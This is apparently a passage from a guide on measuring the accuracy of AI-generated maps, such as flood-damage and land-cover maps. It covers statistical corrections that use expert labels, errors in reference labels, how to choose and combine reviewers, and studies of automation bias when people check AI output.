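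*PPI++* (2023), a later version, gives the AI's predictions less weight when they are poor. This made almost no difference on the Amazon data, where the predictions were accurate. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) splits the labels into parts so that the same labels can both train and correct the model, and it produced narrower intervals than the original method. With 800 labels, *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) produced intervals 9% narrower than those from PPI++, roughly the gain expected from 20% more labels.

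For yes-or-no labels, the stratified formula is slightly more precise than prediction-powered inference. For the same 1,000 buildings, it gives a margin of about ±1,280. Prediction-powered inference is therefore more useful when the AI outputs a quantity, such as the share of each block covered by trees. Tyukavina and colleagues report results from a closely related method, which used an existing map to make estimates from finer images of sample blocks more precise. For wheat in Punjab, Pakistan, the map cut the standard error from 9.0% to 3.6%. Achieving this without the map would take about six times as many blocks. For lost tree cover in Peru, the map cut the error from 9.1% to 5.1%, equivalent to using about three times as many blocks.

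A single correction for the whole region can distort comparisons within it. Suppose two districts of equal size both have 10% of their buildings damaged, but the AI reports 6% in one and 12% in the other. The AI's average is 1 point too low, so the correction adds 1 point to each district, giving 7% and 13%. One district still appears to have almost twice as much damage as the other. Mozer shows that adding more labels does not reduce this kind of bias. The office has to correct each district separately, with enough expert labels in each.

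### When the expert labels are not a random sample

Many offices already have field labels collected for another purpose, often near roads or on large plots. In *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how much such labels distort estimates of map quality. They worked in five European regions where official registers list the crop on every declared parcel, so they knew the true quality of each map. They simulated six common ways of collecting labels and measured map quality with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

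Ordinary tests on the biased labels overstated the score by up to 0.20, with the largest error when the sample favoured large parcels. Sampling near roads made little difference in these regions. Testing on separate 5 km blocks, a common safeguard against near-identical neighbours, still left an error of up to 0.18 because all the test labels came from the same kinds of places.

Zaytar and colleagues reduced the largest error to 0.07 with a weighted form of prediction-powered inference. They trained a second model to distinguish the labelled parcels from a random selection of all parcels. If this model gives a labelled parcel a probability *q* of being in the labelled set, the parcel gets a weight of (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*. A parcel with *q* = 0.8, typical of the places field teams visit, gets a weight of 0.25, and one with *q* = 0.2 gets a weight of 4. A simpler method with the same weights did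 almost as well, so most of the improvement came from the weights.

Weighting can't make up for a kind of place that nobody visited. It can also make the result depend on very few labels. If 99 labels have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the whole set is only about as informative as four equally weighted labels. This is a concern in the researchers' Kenyan example, where helmet cameras recorded crops along roads. The correction lowered the map's score from 0.93 to 0.61, but it relied on a small number of heavily weighted labels. The true score is unknown because nobody has complete reference labels for that region.

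Shirota (2026), in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, explains that a designed random sample is safer because the office knows each place's chance of selection and can use it to correct the estimate without bias, however strongly neighbouring errors resemble each other. When those chances are unknown, the estimate may keep a fixed error that the confidence interval does not account for. Old field labels can still help plan a new sample, but even a few hundred randomly chosen checks are better evidence of how good the map is.

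### When the experts' labels are wrong

All these methods treat the experts' labels as correct, and critics object that experts make mistakes too. In some studies, experts labelling the same images disagreed on at least 30% of cases. Even a much lower error rate can distort the estimate when damage is rare.

Suppose the experts in the flood example mislabel 5% of buildings at random, whether damaged or not:

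| | Correct labels | 5% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sample, share damaged | 80% | 77% |
| Unflagged sample, share damaged | 3% | 7.7% |
| Estimated missed buildings | 2,700 | 6,930 |
| Estimated damaged buildings | 10,700 | 14,630 |
| Estimated recall | 75% | 53% |

Almost all of the change comes from the unflagged group. Of its 200 checked buildings, 194 are undamaged, and mislabelling 5% of them as damaged adds about ten false cases to the six real ones. The new margin is about ±3,400, so the interval no longer contains the true figure of 10,700. Checking more buildings would narrow the interval but would not correct this error.

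Random mistakes like these usually make the AI look worse than it is, but mistakes that the experts share with the AI make it look better. If the experts work from the same satellite image as the model, they may overlook three of the six damaged buildings the model missed. The estimated number of damaged buildings then falls to 9,350, and recall appears to rise to 86%. Tyukavina and colleagues cite a simulation in which reference labels shared half of their errors with one of several maps. That map ranked first every time, even when its true accuracy was up to 13 points below another map's.

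The best way to reduce errors in the reference labels is to use a better source, such as a field visit or a sharper image. Experts should also label each building without seeing the AI's answer, so that they are less likely to repeat its mistakes. The protocol recommends that several experts label the same building independently, then discuss disagreements until they reach a consensus. They can mark labels as uncertain, but the office should keep those buildings in the sample, because the hard cases are part of what it wants to measure.

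In the flood example, the office could send someone to visit the 15 or so unflagged buildings the experts labelled as damaged. Removing the ten or so that are not actually damaged would correct most of the error with little work. The list should also include some buildings the experts labelled as undamaged, so that the visitor doesn't know which answer to expect and the office can see whether the experts overlook damage.

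If the office knows how often its experts are wrong, it can also correct the estimate mathematically. When they mislabel damaged and undamaged buildings at the same rate *e*, independently of the AI's errors, the true share in each group is

*(observed share − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)*

For the unflagged group, this gives (0.077 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90 = 0.03, the correct value. But assuming that *e* is 4% or 6% instead of 5% changes the estimated number of damaged buildings by about 900, so the office has to measure *e* on a subset with very reliable labels, such as a few hundred buildings that a surveyor has inspected. If the office can afford only one set of labels, their accuracy matters more than their number. In a comparison that Tyukavina and colleagues cite, 100 reference labels that were 99% accurate gave a better estimate of a map's overall accuracy than 10,000 labels that were 95% accurate.

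## Choosing who reviews

Even a 5% error rate among the experts badly distorted the flood estimate, so the choice of reviewers matters. A review may require knowledge of the spatial method, image reading, the subject (such as hydrology, building structures or forestry) or the place. Few people have all of these, so an office should choose reviewers according to the errors it expects.

### What each kind of reviewer can see

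| Knowledge | Errors this reviewer can catch | Errors this reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial method (GIS analyst) | A buffer in feet instead of metres, slope computed on a grid in degrees, homes counted twice | A golf course in the park layer, a flood limit that suits a different river |
| Image reading (image analyst) | A cloud shadow labelled as water, two houses outlined as one | Damage that is invisible from above, a park that charges for entry |
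| Subject (hydrologist, structural engineer, forester) | Water mapped where it could not have flowed, a timber plantation labelled as natural forest | A wrong unit that gives a believable total, a bridge that closed last week |
| Place (resident, local official) | A locked gate, a missing footbridge, a house that was already a ruin before the flood | An error in the coordinate system that changes every area by a few percent |

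Each reviewer also needs to see the layer where the error would appear. A hydrologist who receives only the number of residents cut off in each district can't tell whether the water is in the wrong place.

An office needs an expert when a short guide with pictures can't teach someone to recognize the error, or when the law requires a licensed professional. If the image doesn't show the error, the expert has to visit the site, as when a structural engineer decides whether a cracked house is safe. A trained volunteer is enough when the answer is visible, the guide can define it, and the volunteer has passed a test on cases with reliable reference labels. In *Floating Forests* (2018), fifteen volunteers traced patches of kelp on each satellite photograph of a coastline, and their combined outlines were about as accurate as those of experts.

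### Experts and volunteers on the same images

Experts do better when there are many possible labels. On the website Geo-Wiki, volunteers label land cover on satellite images from Google Earth. *Comparing the Quality of Crowdsourced Data Contributed by Expert and Non-Experts* (2013), by See, Comber and colleagues, compared 29 people with a background in remote sensing or spatial science with 33 who had little or none. Both groups chose among ten types of land cover for squares 1 km wide. The researchers scored both groups at places where three other experts had agreed on the answer.

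The experts were right 69% of the time on the first set of test places and 72% on the second, compared with 62% for the non-experts on both. On a third set, which contained only farmland and had sharper images, the experts reached 85% and the non-experts 66%. Experts had little advantage in a simpler task, estimating how much human activity was visible in a square. When the same place came up twice, people in both groups gave it the same label only about 76% of the time, so an office can find doubtful cases by showing a reviewer the same places twice. *A global dataset of crowdsourced land cover and land use reference data*, by Geo-Wiki researchers, warns that the volunteers' labels alone are not good enough to validate a map.

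Some of the same researchers ran a game called Cropland Capture, which asked only whether an image contained any cropland. Salk, Sturn and colleagues (2016), in *Local Knowledge and Professional Background Have a Minimal Impact*, found that remote-sensing professionals did no better than other players. But the study measured accuracy as agreement with the majority of players, which could hide a real advantage because a professional who was right when most players were wrong was marked wrong.

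Local knowledge also made little difference. Players agreed with the majority on 92.1% of images from their own country and 91.4% of images from elsewhere. The researchers then picked 84 images of pasture in western Britain and Ireland that many players had mistaken for cropland because of the hedges and stone walls around the fields. They used Google Earth and street-level photographs to confirm that the images contained no cropland. British and Irish players wrongly saw cropland in 96% of their ratings, and other players in 97%.

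However, a reviewer can live in a country without knowing the place under review. In a study of road types that Salk and colleagues cite, accuracy rose from 68% to 92% when local volunteers collected the data. A city choosing a local reviewer for its park layer should therefore look for someone who regularly walks in the district.

### How far experts agree

Agreement between experts varies substantially between types of land cover, according to *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data. In *Limitations of majority agreement in crowdsourced image interpretation*, Salk, Sturn and colleagues (2016) gave two remote-sensing specialists 343 images from Cropland Capture, many of them chosen because they were difficult. The specialists gave the same answer for 66.5% of the images. For 7%, one saw cropland and the other saw none. For the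 rest, one answered "maybe" and the other gave a definite answer.

The specialists then discussed the disputed images with a third researcher and concluded that more than 40% of them were impossible to classify. Showing the same images to another expert would not settle these cases.

A building's damage label can depend heavily on the image used. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared damage labels from drone and satellite images of 15,814 buildings after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. Both sets of labels used the same scale, and the satellite labellers did not see the drone images. The labels differed for 32% of the buildings when the researchers used the satellite image closest in date, and for 29% even when they picked the one that agreed best with the drone label.

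Labels from two satellite images of the same building differed only 7.4% of the time. That figure probably understates how much independent readers would disagree, because a committee reviewed all the satellite images of each building together.

The satellite labels showed less damage than the drone labels. When the drone label was "minor damage", the satellite label was more often "no damage" than "minor damage". Both sets had about the same number of destroyed buildings. Manzini and colleagues had no ground inspections, so they could not determine which labels were right. Drone images show more detail, but flood damage may not be fully visible from any height.

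The paper also describes a case from Lake Charles, Louisiana, where agencies relied on drone images after Hurricane Laura instead of inspecting buildings on the ground. People mislabelled the damage, and repairable houses were demolished as a result. An office should send someone qualified to inspect a structure before ordering its demolition. Volunteers looking at satellite images may be enough for deciding which streets to inspect first.

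### Correcting roads and buildings drawn by AI

Volunteers already correct AI output on OpenStreetMap, and several studies have measured how well this works. *Machine-Assisted Map Editing* (2019) tested an editor in which people check roads that software has inferred from images. Compared with mapping by hand for the same amount of time, participants achieved 1.7 times the coverage in one test and added 3.5 times as many roads in another, with comparable error rates.

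The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), which coordinates volunteer mapping for aid work, designed an experiment with beginners and experienced mappers. Percival, its director of technology innovation, announced that participants would be randomly assigned to map buildings with or without AI. Posting for HOT, bo_hot (2021) reported that AI made beginners much faster without significantly changing the quality of their mapping. Experienced mappers slowed down at first and then became more efficient, also without a change in quality.

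When volunteers map faster at the same accuracy, validators have more errors to find per hour. If a beginner maps 200 buildings an hour instead of 100 and still gets 80% right, validators receive 40 errors an hour instead of 20. HOT warned that AI could worsen this "validation bottleneck", so an office that gives AI tools to volunteers should also budget more time for experienced people to check the work.

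A later test was less favourable to AI. HOT's tool fAIr draws building outlines for people to accept or correct. In *User testing of AI-assisted mapping tool fAIr* (2025), researchers at Masaryk University describe a test of its first version. Twenty-six people mapped buildings for 45 minutes with fAIr and for 45 minutes by hand in a standard editor:

| | Correct by hand | Correct with AI | Buildings per minute by hand | Buildings per minute with AI |
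|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 79% | 80% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Experienced mappers | 93% | 75% | 5.7 | 1.8 |

The experienced mappers lost their whole advantage when they used fAIr. The AI often merged separate buildings into one outline, and mappers could not draw complex shapes properly in the tool, whereas the standard editor had special features for drawing buildings. The result shows that a skilled reviewer is of little use if the software makes errors hard to fix, though a newer version of fAIr may do better.

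These studies measured the finished maps, not what people change when they correct the AI's work. HeiGIT, a geoinformation institute in Heidelberg, designed an experiment to study this with 37 youth mappers from two universities in Ghana. According to HeiGIT's *AI-assisted mapping*, each person corrected AI-drawn roads in an area of about 7,900 km², in a region they knew. Some worked on the same area as others without knowing it, so the researchers could compare their edits. Participants also reported how much they trusted the AI data. HeiGIT has published only the design, so there is no evidence yet on whether different people correct the same errors. Even if they do, someone would have to check the roads against a better source to know whether the corrections are right.

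An office should not count on later volunteers to find what the first reviewer missed. Heidelberg University's *AI-Generated Buildings in OpenStreetMap* reports that people modify AI-generated buildings less often than other buildings. The university's summary suggests that the AI-generated buildings are not being kept up to date, although they might simply need fewer corrections. Reviewers may also struggle to find AI-drawn features. HeiGIT's *Transparency and trust in collaborative mapping* describes community complaints that AI-assisted roads are inadequately tagged.

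### Combining several reviewers

Suppose three reviewers judge whether buildings are damaged. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 89.6% of the time, because all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The first two reviewers will agree on 68% of the buildings, and a third vote can't change those results, so the third reviewer only needs to judge the other 32%. Geo-Wiki's *A method for optimizing volunteer contributions* describes a system that similarly decides when an image has received enough classifications.

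Extra reviewers add much less when they share the same errors. Suppose 10% of the buildings have damage that is invisible from above, so every reviewer working from the satellite image labels them undamaged. If each reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall, they must be right on 88.9% of the other buildings. The majority's accuracy is then:

| Reviewers | All errors independent | 10% of buildings mislead everyone |
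|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 90.0% |

In the last column, adding reviewers cannot raise accuracy above 90%. The British and Irish pasture is a more extreme case, because a larger crowd would only have been more certain of the wrong answer.

If reviewers differ in skill, a simple majority can do worse than the best reviewer alone. Suppose an engineer is right 95% of the time, two volunteers are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right only 88.9% of the time, because the volunteers sometimes outvote the engineer when the engineer is right. A standard remedy is to weight each vote by ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the reviewer's accuracy. The engineer's vote then has a weight of 2.94 and each volunteer's has 0.85, so the engineer's vote always decides the result. If the engineer were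 right only 80% of the time, the engineer's weight would be 1.39, and two volunteers who agreed could outvote the engineer.

The office should measure *p* on cases with reliable reference labels. Some methods instead estimate skill from how often reviewers agree, but Salk and colleagues point out that these will probably fail when the crowd is confidently wrong. On the images their specialists had checked, the volunteers' majority vote was wrong 22% of the time. The game may have made this worse by giving players points for agreeing with the majority. When clouds hid the land in an image, for example, many players answered that there was no cropland when they should have answered "maybe".

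Another way to combine reviewers is to send their disputes to an expert. For *BD Open LULC Map* (2025), a land-use map of Dhaka, two groups labelled the same images independently, and experts settled the disagreements. The experts also checked 10% of the pixels the groups agreed on and confirmed more than 98% of the labels in every class.

Checking labels that all reviewers agree on is important because reviewers who make the same error won't dispute it. In the example with invisible damage, three reviewers would disagree on about 27% of the buildings. If an expert labeled all of these correctly, accuracy would rise to 89.9%, but about 14% of the labels on which all three reviewers agreed would still be wrong. An expert who visited 100 randomly chosen buildings with agreed labels would find about 14 errors, but would probably find almost none by looking at the same satellite image.

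Some projects discard cases their reviewers disagree on. In *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2023), at least two people labelled each point without seeing the map's answer, and the researchers kept only the points everyone agreed on. This leaves out many of the places that are hardest to label, so a map may seem more accurate than it is.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

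There is little direct evidence in mapping for or against Arthur and colleagues' worry that analysts who look at less imagery become worse at spotting faint signs. The tests of AI-assisted mapping used short sessions, so they could not detect a loss of skill that builds up over months. The experienced mappers dropped from 93% to 75% with fAIr, but they did well by hand on the same day, so the drop is not evidence of lost skill.

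Practice seems to improve the skill. See and colleagues found that volunteers' accuracy on farmland rose from 71% to 76% during a Geo-Wiki competition that lasted just under two months, although sharper images may explain part of the gain. According to bo_hot, experienced mappers, who had spent years refining their craft, were less likely to accept poor AI predictions for the sake of speed. Newcomers who start by correcting AI outlines may therefore never develop the same judgement, though the Geo-Wiki result doesn't show that skill fades without practice.

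Some loss of skill may be acceptable if the AI reads routine images well. But the office will still need people who can read images unaided when a new sensor or an unfamiliar region causes the AI to fail.

To maintain and measure this skill, the office can have reviewers regularly label images without seeing the AI's answers, as they should already do for audit samples. A team needs to label about 200 images of similar difficulty in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. Five reviewers could label 40 each, but that would measure only the team's accuracy. To detect the same fall in one person, that person would have to label all 200.

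## Setting up the review so that people catch the AI's mistakes

Seeing an AI's answer may change how even a skilled reviewer reads an image. Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong label, such as "damaged" on an intact roof, or to overlook a damaged roof because the AI did not flag it. Undue distrust can lead a reviewer to reject a correct answer. A change to the review screen that reduces automation bias can increase undue distrust, and vice versa, so a good test measures both.

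Adding a person does not always improve on the AI's results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Compared with that better performer, the combination tended to do better when people outperformed the AI and worse when the AI outperformed people. Later experiments help explain why people benefit so little from good advice.

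### Image analysts

In *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues tested 12 expert analysts from the Israeli Air Force on radar images, which look unlike photographs and are hard to read. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some military targets and the rest decoys. In half of the sets, red boxes marked the objects a simulated recognition system picked out, and the researchers told the analysts what share of the boxes were right. The other sets showed mirror images without boxes.

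| Share of boxes that were right | Targets found without boxes | Targets found with boxes | Decoys marked without boxes | Decoys marked with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.6% | 71.0% | 17.7% | 27.3% |
| 50% | 69.1% | 68.6% | 23.6% | 23.3% |
| 33% | 65.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 20.8% |

With the most reliable boxes, the analysts marked objects more readily, so they found more targets but also marked more decoys. Their ability to tell targets from decoys did not change significantly with the reliability of the boxes. Whether marking more objects helps depends on how common the targets are. If 100 of 1,000 buildings were damaged and reviewers responded as these analysts did to the 80% boxes, they would find 13 more damaged buildings and wrongly mark 86 more intact ones.

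The analysts found fewer targets with the least reliable boxes than with no boxes, so an aid that people distrust can be worse than none. The published figures combine boxed and unboxed targets, so they don't show whether the analysts overlooked the targets the system missed.

An AI's label can also mislead reviewers who don't trust machines. People with a hypothesis in mind tend to look for evidence that supports it and give that evidence too much weight, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2009), in *Confirmation Bias in the Analysis of Remote Sensing Data*, tested this on ten professionals who identify substances from the wavelengths of light the substances absorb. The study didn't involve AI, but an AI's label gives reviewers a hypothesis in much the same way.

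Each analyst worked through six problems. Every problem came with a proposed explanation, such as a chemical plant polluting the coast with ethylene glycol. The data supported three explanations and contradicted the other three. Five analysts reasoned as they liked, while the other five filled in a form that split the argument into steps, with a question at each step about what else could have caused it. For the chemical plant, other possible causes included remnants of an earlier spill, a similar chemical that absorbs the same wavelengths, and a faulty sensor.

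When the data contradicted the explanation, analysts without the form still accepted it in 7 of 15 answers, compared with 2 of 15 for those with the form. Both groups did about equally well when the explanation was true (12 and 13 right out of 15), so the form did not simply make people sceptical. Analysts with the form considered more than twice as many alternative causes. The form helped even though about 15% of the alternatives they wrote down made no logical sense. It also raised the average time per problem from 19 to 31 minutes, and Lehner and colleagues attribute the benefit to that extra thought. With five people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

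A reviewer of a radar flood map could use a shorter version of the form. Floodwater looks dark in radar images, but so do smooth asphalt and the radar shadow behind a hill. The form could have the reviewer rule these out before confirming that a district is flooded.

### Radiologists

Radiologists also search images for rare features, increasingly with an AI's marks on the screen, and researchers have tested them far more often than they have tested image analysts. The largest of these experiments, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The reference labels came from five chest specialists.

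The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's probabilities improved accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a disease a very low probability, but less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that the disease was absent.

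Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

*log of final odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × log of own odds*

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to their own information. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight (*b* was smaller than *d*). They also treated its answer as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at.

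A reviewer can give the AI too little weight on one roof and too much on the next, depending on whether the AI's evidence is independent of the reviewer's. Suppose half the roofs in a district are damaged. A reviewer sees a blue tarpaulin on one of them and puts the chance of damage at 70%, which is odds of 2.33 to 1. The AI also gives 70%. If the AI used a separate image with independent evidence, the combined odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, a chance of 84%. A reviewer who gives the AI half the proper weight would arrive at 78%, which is too low. But if the AI reacted to the same tarpaulin in the same image, its answer adds no information and the chance is still 70%, so 78% is too high.

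A smaller study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), focused on wrong advice. Ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with marks from a commercial AI. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without the AI but only 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per second in these cases, which suggests a less thorough search.

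The AI's false alarms did not have the same effect. In 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. However, both results would also appear if the readers had become less willing to mark anything in the second round. Everyone read without AI first, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the AI from that of the repeat reading. Hall (2026) also reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience with AI, so they might learn to search more thoroughly with practice.

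*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong labels had a larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were right, all groups graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When they were wrong, this fell to 20% for inexperienced readers, 25% for moderately experienced readers and 46% for very experienced ones. Damage ratings such as "minor" and "major" also form a scale with unclear boundaries, so reviewers of damage maps may be similarly easy to sway.

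AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a study by Gommers and colleagues in which AI support improved detection and drew radiologists' eyes to suspicious areas. This shift of attention could plausibly help when the AI marks the right area and do harm when it misses one.

These findings apply best to reviewing labels on images, where a trained person also looks for something rare and may stop searching too soon. The effects may differ in size, because radiologists see one kind of image thousands of times, while a damage analyst may get a new sensor and a new country with each disaster. Analysts can also sometimes check a doubtful building against another image or a report from the ground. The findings are even less informative about reviewing a GIS agent's work, because no participant had to find a wrong buffer distance or a missing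 step.

### Cadets, faces and noisy photographs

Other experiments used simpler tasks and many more people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

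In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the gap. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in the practice rounds compared with the public's 52%, and they took the survey three years later than the public.

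The researchers counted both groups as rejecting correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make undue distrust far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high, because the count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. It covers 516 of the cadets' rounds, which is roughly the total number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice.

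*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from people or from an AI, that was right exactly half the time. Participants agreed with 76% of the right predictions and 43% of the wrong ones, which the researchers interpret as sensible, selective use. But in an earlier study without predictions, people judged such faces correctly about 67% of the time. At that accuracy, people who ignored the predictions would still agree with about 67% of the right ones and 33% of the wrong ones. By this comparison, the predictions raised agreement by about 10 percentage points whether they were right or wrong.

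Predictions from the "AI" and from people had about the same effect overall, but among participants who got the AI's predictions, those with a more favourable attitude to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Pearson and colleagues found no similar effect of trust in people among those who got human predictions. An office might therefore watch for enthusiasm about AI among its reviewers as well as distrust.

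*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) found no automation bias. In the experiment, 132 online workers sorted 256 distorted photographs of everyday things, such as bears and bicycles, into 16 categories. Each person worked with one of three AIs, which were less accurate than unaided people, about as accurate or more accurate. People's accuracy improved with all three. It came close to the upper limit, which was the share of images that either the person or the AI had classified correctly.

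The researchers tested for automation bias by checking whether people did better than someone who always copied the AI. People could pass this test and still accept many of the AI's wrong answers. Even so, it is impressive that people improved with help from a weaker AI. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that they improved because they knew how well they recognize everyday objects, had to think in order to state their confidence, and learned the AI's weaknesses by seeing the right answer after every image. Reviewers of damage maps rarely get such feedback.

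### Why the results differ

The AI's accuracy affects both how people behave and how much their behaviour matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. But a more accurate AI also makes fewer mistakes for people to miss. Suppose reviewers with AI find 32 percentage points less of the damage that the AI missed, the drop in Taib and colleagues' study. To find as much damage in total as they would without AI, they have to do better on the damage it flagged:

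| Share of damage the AI flags | Improvement needed on flagged damage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32 points |
| 75% | 10.7 points |
| 90% | 3.6 points |
| 99% | 0.3 points |

If an AI flags 99% of the damage, reviewers can find more damage in total even if they overlook nearly everything the AI misses. The missed damage may still matter greatly if it is all in one district or one type of building.

The mix of cases also differs from real work. Of Taib and colleagues' 60 mammograms, 40 showed cancer and the AI was wrong on 28. Researchers choose such sets because ordinary screening would produce too few errors to study. These studies can measure how people respond to a wrong answer, but not how many wrong answers they would miss in normal use. A reviewer who sees one error a month may pay less attention than a participant who sees one every few minutes.

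Experience gives reviewers only partial protection, at best, against the AI's mistakes. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced readers still graded more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test with nine readers and 20 brain scans. False alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 63% to 23%, but very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Lehner and colleagues found no consistent benefit from experience, but all their participants were professionals. Brief training on the AI may not be enough either. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists 50 examples of its output and tested their understanding of the instructions, but the AI still did not improve their average accuracy.

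There is little evidence that higher stakes make people more careful. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this did not significantly change the results. Stakes can also affect which mistake people prefer to make. A colleague of Lehner's team suggested that analysts accepted false reports of chemical spills out of caution, because missing a real spill would be worse. That could explain some of the false alarms, but not why the form reduced them.

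### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers are often advised to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The cadets did this and rarely adopted wrong advice, whereas the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw the AI's suggestion while judging and often adopted it when it was wrong. The tasks were too different for this comparison to show whether recording a judgement first helps.

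A study led by the radiologist Pesapane tested whether it matters if readers see the AI's rating before or after making their own decision. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Readers followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and changed to it in 33.9% when they saw it after their first decision. With 180 cases in each group, the margin on this difference is about ±10 percentage points, so the study neither shows nor rules out a benefit from showing the AI's rating second.

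Recording the first judgement also lets the office measure how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one, and the reverse, wherever it later obtains reference labels. It also preserves what a reviewer found before the AI influenced them. If a reviewer marks a damaged roof and then withdraws the mark because the AI shows nothing there, the software should prompt for a reason and keep the original mark for a second person to check.

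The order in which reviewers see the image and the AI's flags matters most for damage the AI has missed. If the flags appear at once, the reviewer may look only at them. A better screen would first show the image in tiles without flags, then reveal each tile's flags after the reviewer has searched it. Searching every tile takes far longer than checking flags, so an office may be able to do this only for selected districts or a random share of tiles.

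Reviewing a GIS agent's plan could work in a similar way. Before opening the plan for the park analysis, the analyst would write down the distance, CRS and rough number of homes they expect. Software could then highlight any differences. A buffer of 400 feet would stand out against a written "400 m", even if the analyst would have accepted it on a quick reading.

### What the screen should show

The clearest improvement in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment came from giving people information the AI lacked. For a damage map, that could be photographs from the ground, emergency calls or an image from before the flood. For the park layer, it could be ownership records and opening hours. Reviewers who see only what the AI has already seen will probably add less.

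Luo and Lou propose mapping uncertainty, which might help reviewers see where to look, but none of these experiments tested such a map. The indirect evidence is mixed. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues showed the AI's probabilities in shades of green, and their participants used the advice well. The radiologists also saw probabilities, but did worse when the probabilities were mid-range. A cautious design would show the AI's label only where the AI is confident and mark doubtful buildings "unsure".

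The map also needs a separate symbol for places the AI could not assess. If clouds hid a neighbourhood and the map leaves it blank, a reviewer could easily assume it was undamaged. Hatching the area would prevent this mistake with almost no extra work.

Some systems explain a label by highlighting the parts of the image that influenced it. In the study led by Pesapane, the share of wrong ratings that readers followed fell by about half with these heatmaps, to 17.8% when they saw the rating first and 17.2% when they saw it second. But everyone used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about nine points even though the predictions came with explanations. An office should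 therefore test a heatmap on wrong labels before relying on it.

Telling reviewers how reliable the AI is changes their behaviour, at least among trained people. The radar analysts adjusted to the stated reliability. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The young people in the comparison group responded almost the same way to both descriptions. However, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after a warning that the system was unreliable.

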